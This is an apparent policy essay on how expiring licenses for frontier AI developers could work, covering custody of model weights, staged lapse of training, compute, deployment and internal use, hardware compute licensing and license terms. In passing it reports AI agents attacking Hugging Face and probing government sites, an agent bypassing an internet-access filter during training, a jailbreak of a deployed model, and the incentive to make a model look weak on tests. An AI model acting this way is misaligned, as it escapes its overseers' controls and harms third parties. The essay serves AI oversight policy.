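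But competition also gives a developer a strong reason to satisfy the regulator early, because every week without a license helps its rivals. If the whole statute lapsed, all American developers would have to stop together. If only one developer's license lapsed, the regulator could block the leading company from buying that developer's weights. Hiring would be harder to control, since few legislatures would forbid engineers from leaving an employer that had failed an audit. Foreign competitors would gain in either case, and one country's licensing scheme cannot fully prevent that.

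Unlike an army, a developer can also escape its legislature by moving abroad. Biddle's bank got a new charter from another legislature without leaving its building in Philadelphia. Moving would be harder for an AI company, because it would have to leave behind its data centers and their power supplies, and some of its engineers would refuse to emigrate. But it could send its model weights abroad over a network within hours. Export controls, which the US government has already used on Anthropic's models, can make that illegal. They would be less effective against a company that had spent its licensed years building data centers overseas and already had copies there. The license would have to cover those copies from the start, and the regulator would need the host country's help to inspect them.

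Finally, an army that has stopped obeying its officers is a danger, which probably helps explain why Parliament has always renewed the Act. An unlicensed company with powerful models poses a similar danger. If officials believed that expiry would leave the model weights badly guarded, they would be under pressure to renew the license no matter what the company had done, and its executives would know it. The threat of a lapse is believable only if the public would be reasonably safe afterward. Howe described no arrangement for guarding the armories after expiry, so the designers of an AI license would have to look elsewhere for a way to secure the weights.

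### Duties that outlast the license

American nuclear law faced this problem because the owner of a closed power plant still has its spent fuel. A reactor license has a fixed term, but under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.51(b), the license of a permanently closed plant continues past its expiry date until the regulator ends it in writing. During that time it authorizes only owning and possessing the plant. The owner must keep the plant and any spent fuel in a safe condition and take steps toward dismantling and decontaminating the plant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continuation of license*.

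The permission to operate ends separately. An owner that decides to close a reactor permanently must certify this to the commission within 30 days, and certify again once it has removed the fuel. Once the commission has recorded both certificates, the license no longer allows the owner to run the reactor or put fuel back into it, according to eCFR's *Termination of license*. The cleanup may then take up to 60 years.

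The owner of a closed plant has often chosen to stop, unlike a company whose renewal a regulator has refused. Other nuclear rules are a closer match. Under one rule in the eCFR, a license expires after the commission refuses to renew it but continues, if necessary, to cover possession of the licensed material. FindLaw has the same rule for special nuclear material, a category that includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Under both rules, an owner who is refused renewal remains responsible for the dangerous material.

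A developer could have a possession-only license of the same kind. The license would let it keep its weights as long as it met the custody duties, but run them only for a few listed uses.

Securing the weights is the most urgent duty. The company would have to store them in a few known places, restrict access, and get approval before copying or moving them. In the coup scenario, though, the people guarding the weights may be the people the public needs protection from. A sensible rule would require the company to encrypt the weights and give one of the keys to an outside custodian, so that executives could not load a model without the custodian.

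Monitoring would show whether the models had stopped running. Within days of expiry, the company would certify that it had removed them from its working machines, much as a reactor owner certifies that the fuel has been removed. It would then send the regulator records of its chips' activity. Those records should be separate from the accounts of any affiliate or successor, because the affairs of Biddle's two banks became hard to tell apart.

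Companies would also have to report incidents such as thefts, attempts to get at the weights, and unauthorized runs. An unlicensed company would have a reason to hide these, because they would count against its next application. The statute could reduce that temptation by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

Safety research is the hardest duty to write into law because it requires running the models. Investigators can't test a model for a hidden loyalty while it sits in storage, and the company may need to fix a weakness in a system that customers will use again after renewal. But executives could also call whatever they wanted to do "safety research". The nuclear rules suggest one limit. A reactor owner submits a plan for dismantling the plant and must tell the commission in writing before departing from it. A developer could likewise file a research plan stating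 how much computing power it would use, and would need approval for any change.

All this costs money at a time when the company may have little coming in. The nuclear rules require owners to have funds for decommissioning, and a power plant's owner may not draw the fund below the amount needed to keep the reactor in safe storage. Owners of some smaller facilities that delay cleanup have the option of keeping the money in an account they don't control. An AI developer could pay enough into a similar account during its licensed years to cover guards, security engineers and auditors through a long lapse.

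Inspectors can count spent fuel rods, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so custody would depend heavily on access records. A company can also delete a model, unlike spent fuel, and deletion would remove the need to guard it. The regulator should be able to examine the model first, because deletion would destroy the evidence of any hidden loyalty. Neither custody nor deletion helps with weights that a developer has already published, because anyone may have a copy.

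Custody duties for AI models should last until the company has a new license, a licensed company has taken over the weights with the regulator's approval, or inspectors have confirmed that the weights were deleted. A fixed deadline could pass before the risk is gone. Congress gave the bank two years to wind up under its charter, and when that period was almost over the new bank still held nearly $16 million in old notes that it could put back into circulation. Under the nuclear rules, the commission decides when a power reactor's license ends, and it does so only after the owner has finished dismantling the plant and a radiation survey has shown that the site is fit for release. Congress would have to put the custody duties, and the agency that enforces them, in permanent law. If they were part of the statute that expires, a failed vote would free the company from these duties just when it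 lost its license.

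## Choose which rights lapse: training, computing power, deployment, internal use

A developer that keeps only custody of its model weights has lost four rights: to train new models, to use computing power on a large scale, to deploy models to the public, and to use them inside the company. Congress could end all four on the day the license expires or stagger them. The choice matters because ending some rights mainly hurts the company while ending others hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, and because some bans are much easier to evade than others.

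### Training

When the license expired, the developer would have to stop any training run above the compute threshold and could not start another. The company and its investors would bear most of the losses. Customers would keep using the existing models and would notice only a delay in the next one.

With a compute threshold, both sides can know in advance which runs the ban covers, because engineers can estimate a run's total operations before it starts. Training a large language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^25 operations, slightly below a threshold of 10^26.

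The threshold is only a rough guide to what a model can do, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed, and it becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A company without a license could then legally build a model as capable as one that requires a license today. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. A licensed developer trying to build the most capable model will probably stay far above a fixed threshold, but one whose license has expired has every reason to aim just below it.

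Congress could set a lower threshold for companies whose licenses have lapsed and add up all of a company's training over a month, so that splitting a large run into smaller ones would gain nothing. In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei prefers a limit based on capability. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he would let an agency block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without suitable safety measures. Such a limit would not weaken as training became more efficient, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until much of its training is done. A monthly limit on operations would be easier to check for a company without a license, and capability tests could identify models that stayed within that limit but were still too capable.

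Several companies stopped training in 2026 without any law requiring it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

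OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models, but not its less capable ones. OpenAI tied the restart to better safeguards instead of a date, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The company stayed in business through both stoppages.

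Anthropic instead delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would wait longer if security had not improved enough by then. No incident had caused the delay. Smaller research runs continued, and UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

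Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a group of global share indexes. It also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, so some investors already knew about it.

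These cases are good evidence that a frontier company can survive several weeks without its main training work, but weaker evidence about the effects of a lapse, because the companies chose when to stop and restart. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could lose its place at the frontier during a six-month lapse.

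The company would also have to keep paying for its chips. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, another AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Leaving all that capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion in rent. A ban on training alone would waste much less, because a developer that could still sell its services would use many of the chips to serve customers.

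The regulator could detect a large training run because it ties up thousands of chips for weeks, draws a lot of electricity, and needs very fast connections between the chips. Suppliers and staff would also know about it. But Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining starts, so the regulator would still need a record of what the company had planned. A license could require developers to register each large run before it begins and report when it stops.

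A developer could evade a ban on training by training abroad, using an affiliate, or describing a large run as a repair to an existing model. It could also rush to finish a run in the last weeks of its license. The new model would be lawful, and if the ban covered only training, the developer could still use it.

### Computing power

A developer that lost all its computing power would have to stop training, sales and internal use at the same time. It would also have to stop some of its custody work, because it needs machines to guard its weights and detect intruders. Lawmakers would do better to reduce its computing power to a fixed level than to cut it to zero.

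If Congress passed a law allowing it, the government could limit a developer's computing power today by giving orders to suppliers. Many developers rent much of their capacity, and Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years in addition to its contracts with SpaceXAI. A cloud provider can close an account or reduce the number of machines within hours. It can restore them just as fast, unless it has rented them to somebody else in the meantime. That is a real risk for the developer because competition for computing power is intense, according to Anthropic's prospectus as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

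The company's customers would lose service at once unless the law allowed it to keep serving them. Computing providers would lose rent, and the statute should protect them from lawsuits for obeying the order. A provider can easily count the chips a customer uses, but it may not know whether the customer is using them to train a model or to answer questions. A developer could get around the order by renting through another company or in another country, though ControlAI's plan for licensing data centers and cloud providers would make that harder. A company that owns its data centers has no landlord to cut it off, so the regulator would have to send inspectors or ask the electricity supplier to act.

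Some researchers want to build the check into the chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic license. In a simple version, the regulator would send each chip a digitally signed message every month with the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of operations. The chip would check the signature and reject old serial numbers, so that the owner could not use the same message twice. A meter inside the chip would count the operations, and the chip would stop or slow down when the allowance ran out, until a new message arrived.

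Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days. To authorize 30 days of work, the regulator would give each chip an allowance of about 1.04 × 10^21 operations.

The regulator would have to time the allowances carefully, because a developer could use them after its license expired. If the regulator issued 90 days of work the day before expiry, the developer could still complete three runs of 10^26 operations. Even with monthly messages, a developer that ran its chips at half speed throughout December would have 15 days of full-speed work left for January, enough for half a run. Each message would therefore also need an end date, and the chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back.

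Slowing the chips enough to make frontier training impractical could still leave a small group with a powerful private tool. At 1% of the chips' normal speed, the same training run would take almost eight years, but the system would still have the capacity of 1,000 ordinary chips. Insiders could use that capacity to run many copies of a model they had already trained.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design, in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can check what the chip is doing and block it. The second processor could require a current license only for certain work, such as a computation above a threshold. It could also require a software update at a fixed interval, perhaps every three months, and shut the chip down if the owner did not install one. If someone tried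 to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

Nobody can base a license on this design yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering, the privacy of chip owners, cost and production time as open problems. Chips without the mechanism would keep working after a lapse, and developers have already bought or rented very large numbers of them. In the first years of a licensing scheme, the regulator would have to depend on cloud providers, inspectors and staff.

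Cutting off cloud accounts works with ordinary chips and lets a person judge each case, but that person can delay, make an exception for a friend, or misunderstand what the customer is doing. Chip licenses could cut off computing power on the exact expiry date, even in a data center the developer owns, without any action by the regulator. In that respect they are the method most like army renewal, because permission would run out unless someone renewed it.

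But whoever issues the signed messages could turn off a large part of the country's AI. A president who controlled the system could stop a rival's models shortly before an election, and a hacker who stole the signing key could unlock every chip. Either could use the system to help carry out a coup, which it is meant to prevent. Petrie and colleagues note that different groups could control the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states. Within one country, the law could divide the signing key among several independent bodies and require most of them to approve ordinary renewals and any change to the rules. No single official could then extend a lapsed license or cut off a valid one. The system would still need a plan for an accidental failure to sign, which could otherwise cut off AI for hospitals and security teams as well as the developer.

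### Deployment and the June 2026 shutdown

Ending the right to deploy would take a developer's models away from everyone outside the company. The US government came close to doing this in June 2026, when its export controls put two of Anthropic's models out of service for 18 days.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order barring every foreign national from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it disabled both models for all customers.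 Its other models remained available.

The Department of Commerce used the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive goods and technology. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comments that a normal regulation requires. The same regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is why the order covered Anthropic's staff.

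The order resembled an expired license in legal form. It required Anthropic to have a license, which it lacked, to provide the models to foreigners, but did not permanently ban the company from doing so. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

The letter's legal basis was open to challenge. A foreign customer who sends a model a question receives an answer, not the model itself, and Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether the provider has exported anything. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter might be too badly drafted to restrict use through a chatbot at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Members of the House asked the department which legal powers it had relied on and whether it had first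 consulted other agencies and notified the public, as required (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). A licensing statute could avoid this dispute by defining deployment to include answering questions over a network.

When the controls ended, Anthropic said the government had acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). The method could make the model find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and also worked on other companies' models. Maldonado notes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the government presented its evidence orally and that the public accounts conflict. According to one report, White House adviser David Sacks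 claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, while Anthropic said nobody had shown it a bypass that produced a harmful result.

The government restored access in stages. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 in late June. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 began to return to customers worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 went back to only about 100 vetted American institutions. Maldonado criticizes the settlement because the government published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied it. OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request that same month, which is partly why the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing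 System* describes the result as licensing without a law.

Customers had no time to prepare. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared. American cybersecurity workers also lost the models, although the order was meant to keep foreigners from using them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every product that might give their international staff access to the models and to be ready to block or redirect that access.

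Anthropic survived the shutdown easily. Financial Express reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter, which included most of the shutdown, and $16.96 billion in the third. These figures do not measure what the company lost, since its older models stayed on sale and demand was growing fast. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus of possible "significant reputational harm" from similar future orders.

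A known expiry date would give customers time to arrange a substitute, but they would also know every year that they might lose their supplier. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several vendors and to hesitate before using the most capable American models for critical work. Large customers could manage this more easily than a small hospital.

A narrow ban can also become a total one. Under the nationality rule, Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans, so it cut off both. Before lawmakers let one group of users, such as emergency services, keep access after a lapse, they should require developers to build and test a way to serve only that group. The restored access to Mythos 5 suggests this is possible with a short list of approved institutions.

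A ban on deployment is the easiest to enforce, because anyone who still gets an answer from the model can report it. If the developer has kept its chips, it can restore service within hours once the ban ends. During the ban, it might try to continue under another model's name or through a foreign affiliate. It could also sell its models' work instead of access to them. For example, a customer who once used a model to write software would pay the developer to write it. A law that defined deployment as giving outsiders access would not cover such sales.

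A developer expecting to lose its license could publish the weights of its best model the day before expiry and tell its customers to keep using it. That would defeat a ban completely, because nobody can recall the copies. American export rules offer little help, because published software generally falls outside them, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The rule against transferring weights without approval should therefore cover publishing them.

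### Internal use

If only public sales stopped, the company's own staff could keep using every model it had. Executives could also use the chips that had served customers to run more copies of the models on private projects. With customers cut off, this would increase the exclusive advantage that makes an AI-enabled coup possible.

The June order left a gap for internal use. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not its American employees. A company under such an order could lawfully give its best models to a team of citizens while the public had no access.

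Insiders often have better models than the public even when no order is in force. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of its lead by doing so. Holding back a dangerous model can be responsible, but the general public could not use Mythos for those four months.

Internal use also helps a company build its next models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for part of the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from using AI, WPXI reports. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. If it is roughly right, a developer that lost only the right to serve customers would keep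 one of its main ways of getting further ahead.

If the right to internal use lapsed, employees could run the company's advanced models only for a short list of custody tasks, not for research, business or persuasion. Engineers would have to write and test software without them, and work on future models would slow down. Most of the harm would fall on the company, but customers might also be harmed if its security staff relied on a model to find weaknesses in services that were still running. The company could restore internal use within hours of getting a new license.

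In 2026 Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security may go ahead during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to improve its successors, and UA.News reports that an agency could extend the period considerably. Both limits apply only to new models, so neither would stop an executive from using an older model for political purposes.

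Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer was obeying such a limit. Customers don't see internal projects, and requests to a model leave little trace outside the company's own logs. Tech Trenches complains that nobody checks Anthropic's 14 days or publishes a record of which projects used the model, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. The same problem would arise with the custody tasks allowed after a lapse.

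Independent evaluators working inside the company would help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators and has committed to giving them access like an employee's. But Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that developers have not given evaluators everything the promise implied, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators with limited access could miss a secret project. After expiry, the regulator would need activity records from every large group of chips, stored where executives could not change them. The outside custodian of the encryption keys could also refuse to unlock any model that the company had no approved reason to run.

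A developer could still try to use its models through an affiliate or train a smaller model to imitate the large one. The statute should treat the smaller model as the same model if it keeps the abilities that made the original dangerous. Employees could also buy access to a competitor's model, but this is much less worrying because they would get the same access as any other customer, and the competitor could see and refuse unusual requests.

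### The order in which rights should lapse

| Right | What stops on expiry day | Who bears most of the cost | Time to restore | How a violation could come to light | Likely way around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Runs above the threshold | The developer and its investors | Hours or days, but lost progress remains | Chip and electricity use, suppliers, staff | Smaller or foreign runs, or a rush to finish before expiry |
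| Computing power | Use above a fixed level | The developer, suppliers, and customers if service stops | Hours, if the chips are still available | Suppliers' accounts, inspections, possibly the chips themselves | Other renters, foreign data centers, older chips |
| Deployment | Access for outsiders | Customers and the developer | Hours, though customers may have left | Anyone who can still use the model | Selling results, foreign affiliates, open weights |
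| Internal use | Use by staff outside custody work | The developer | Hours | Evaluators, protected records, staff | Hidden projects, false claims of safety work, smaller copies |

Internal use should lapse first, at the moment the license expires, for every model that the public cannot use. This removes the insiders' exclusive advantage and does the least harm to outsiders. Because internal use is also the hardest right to police, the license should provide for evaluators and protected records during its term, when the company still needs the regulator's goodwill. Staff could continue to use models already on sale for a time, under the same safeguards and usage limits as an ordinary customer. Without those limits, an executive could take over all the computing power meant for the public.

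Training above the threshold should end on the same day. Otherwise, the company would keep producing models that its staff would be strongly tempted to use. The stoppages of 2026 suggest that a developer can withstand a pause of a few weeks while it resolves a dispute, particularly if its existing products still bring in income. New deployments should stop too, because a company without a license should not put more capable models into service.

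Existing public services should lapse later, after a period fixed in advance. Hospitals and businesses need time to find another supplier, and in the June shutdown they had only 90 minutes. A developer that kept its full income could ignore the regulator for a long time, which is a reason to end public services immediately. A fixed period meets most of that objection, because the company would know when the income would stop. The regulator should be able to end a service sooner if it is dangerous.

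The developer's computing power should fall as each of its other rights ends. When training stops, suppliers would take back or disconnect the chips set aside for it, so that executives could not quietly give them to an internal project. When public services end, suppliers would also withdraw the chips that ran them. They should make deeper cuts earlier only if the developer breaks the rules. The machines needed to guard the weights should go last, when the developer's custody duties end.

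## Set the length of the term and the rules for expiry day

Once lawmakers have settled which rights end and in what order, they still need to set a date. A short term keeps the regulator's knowledge of a developer current but makes it harder for the developer and its lenders to plan. This tradeoff is unusually sharp in AI because a model can be out of date within months, while the data center that houses it may last for decades.

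### How fast the models change

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

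AI time horizons have grown exponentially, but estimates of the rate differ. METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. This difference matters more for longer licenses.

| Length of license | Growth if horizons double every four months | Growth if they double every 196 days |
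|---|---|---|
| One year | 8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Two years | 64-fold | 13-fold |
| Five years | About 33,000-fold | About 640-fold |

Suppose a developer's best model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, when its license begins. Two years later, at the faster rate, its successor could handle tasks that take a person about six months of full-time work. At the slower rate, the figure would be about five weeks. Five-year projections lie too far beyond anything researchers have measured to be taken literally, but even the slower rate would lengthen the horizon from two working days to five working years over that period.

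The measurements are least reliable for the newest models. Since May 2026, METR's chart *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability.

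A 64-fold longer horizon also doesn't make a model 64 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time seems more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even so, with a doubling time of four months, a 10% error either way would put two-year growth anywhere from 44-fold to 102-fold.

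A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the chart suggests. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict.

However, OpenAI's own figures also show rapid improvement. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete 23% of the time at least doubled in seven months, about the pace of METR's slower trend.

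*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and the new suite includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such poor judgment may slow the automation of research, but it is less reassuring about the risk of a coup, because a plotter would want skills such as hacking, and a computer can easily check whether a hack has worked.

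### Investment and the terms in other fields

Investment cycles are much longer. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, for example, runs for ten years. A data center's building and power connection can last twenty years or more, and companies commonly write off the servers over five or six. If a company buys a chip at the start of a two-year license and writes it off evenly over six years, two-thirds of the chip's cost is still on the books when the license ends.

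If a lender puts the chance of refusal at 5% each time a license comes up for renewal, an annual license has about a 23% chance of lapsing at least once over the six-year life of the chips, because it comes up five times. A two-year license comes up twice, for a chance of about 10%, and an eight-year license wouldn't come up at all. Lenders would charge for that risk. But after a lapse, the developer could still rent the chips to a licensed competitor or to ordinary cloud customers, an alternative that the owner of a nuclear plant doesn't have.

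Congress has licensed slow industries for long periods. A nuclear plant's first license can run for forty years, a limit the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not the technical life of a reactor. Under the U.S. Code, hydropower licenses can last up to fifty years, which gives dam owners time to recover their costs. Broadcast licenses were limited to three years in 1934, but Congress lengthened the term in 1981 and again in 1996, to eight years, largely to reduce paperwork for stations and officials. These reasons don't carry over well to AI, which can change much more during a license term than a dam or a television station does.

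The US Constitution sets a stricter limit, allowing Congress to fund the army for at most two years at a time. Members of the House serve for two years, so every newly elected House has to decide again. Alexander Hamilton defended the clause in the *Federalist Papers*, arguing that it would force Congress to debate regularly whether to keep troops at all. American military law, unlike Britain's, is permanent, so only the army's funding expires.

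Two years is also the best starting point for a frontier license. A one-year term would keep closer pace with new models and match the British orders, but a developer has to apply well before expiry. If it applied six months ahead, the regulator would have only six months of conduct to judge and would be reviewing almost constantly. With the same lead time, a two-year license gives the regulator 18 months of conduct to examine, and a two-year statute gives each new House one vote on renewal.

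Two years is too long a term if judged only by how fast capabilities advance. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that pace, a two-year license would cover 18 such models, so the regulator needs a way to review the license before it expires.

### Fixed dates and triggers

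Congress could have a license end when a developer trains a model above a set capability or amount of compute, instead of on a fixed date. The review would then come when the danger rose, and a company that built nothing new would not face one. But an executive who already has the model he wants would never trigger a review.

A capability trigger would also let whoever measures the model determine when a license ends. Suppose the law ended a license at a time horizon of 24 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from well below that figure to well above it. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could cut the longest horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either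 direction, so a measured 24 hours might really be 10 or 55.

At the faster growth rate, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. Researchers can tolerate that, but it is too imprecise for a court deciding whether a company was breaking the law on a particular day. The developer would also have a reason to make its model look weak in the test.

A trigger works better as an addition to a fixed date, if it can only shorten a license. Compute is the easier quantity to use. The law could require an early review when a developer plans a training run ten times larger than any in its application, and could end the license 90 days later unless the regulator confirmed it. At the recent growth rate of roughly fourfold a year, a developer would reach the tenfold mark after about 20 months, shortly before a two-year license ended, so the trigger would mostly affect companies whose compute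 was growing faster. Outside evaluators who found a dangerous new ability could start the same review, however little compute the model had used.

### One date for all, or several

If all licenses end on the same day, the regulator can compare developers side by side, and no company gains customers because a rival's date came first. Newspapers and legislators will also notice a shared date. But the regulator would have to handle five to ten large reviews at once, and if it ran late, the whole industry could have to shut down. That risk would put it under great pressure to approve everybody.

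If eight developers held two-year licenses with evenly staggered expiry dates, one license would come up for renewal every three months. A small expert staff could manage that, and customers of a developer whose license lapsed could move to a competitor whose license was still in force. However, each renewal would get less public attention, and the competitor would profit from the lapse.

The statute needs a single expiry date, because the legislature is deciding whether anyone may develop frontier AI at all. A date of 30 June in odd-numbered years would give each new Congress, which takes office in January, almost six months to decide. Individual licenses can expire on staggered dates, provided that none outlasts the statute.

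### How hold-over rules empty an expiry date

An expiry date achieves little if the license stays in force after it. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, if the holder of a license for "an activity of a continuing nature" files a timely and sufficient renewal application, the license does not expire until the agency has finally decided that application. To end the license sooner, the agency generally has to give written notice and a chance to comply, unless the violation was willful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A developer could therefore prolong its license by disputing every request for documents, and a developer with a worse record would have more to dispute.

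A maximum term in the statute may not prevent this. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co.* (1957), a shipping company held a temporary permit under a law that capped such permits at 180 days. As the end approached, the Interstate Commerce Commission had not decided whether to grant a permanent permit, so it let the company keep operating until it decided. Seven railroads sued and won in the district court.

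The Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Justice Douglas read the hold-over rule as a supplement to the cap, and saw no reason to make a company close a continuing business only to reopen it after the hearing. The commission had told the Court that a hearing and appeals together almost always took more than 180 days. Without the rule, even an essential service would have had to stop because officials were slow.

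Hydropower owners have still stronger protection. Under the U.S. Code, if the government neither takes over a dam nor issues a new license, the commission in charge must give the current holder an annual license "from year to year". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the terms of the old license continue to apply. This makes sense for a dam, which somebody has to operate safely even while its license is unsettled. But if an AI developer received one annual license, the length of task its models can handle could grow eightfold in that year at the faster growth rate, while the safety conditions would still be those that officials wrote for the older models.

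The Administrative Procedure Act allows a later law to override the general rule in section 558(c) only if that law does so expressly, so a licensing statute should name the section and exclude it. Some legislatures write the possibility of exceptions into the rule itself. Maine's version begins "Except as otherwise provided in this subchapter" (Maine Revised Statutes' *Expiration*).

Another way is to license something that isn't a continuing activity. In *Miami Mds Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), companies that had lost their last bid to extend their construction permits hurried to finish building, and argued that section 558(c) had kept the permits in force in the meantime. A federal appeals court held that the section did not apply because a construction permit does not concern a continuing activity.

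A permit for one training run, with a stated start and finish, looks much like a construction permit. The document should label the permit as non-continuing, because under a rule of the same commission in the Code of Federal Regulations, licenses count as continuing unless their text clearly shows otherwise. This approach would not work for deployment or internal use, which continue from day to day.

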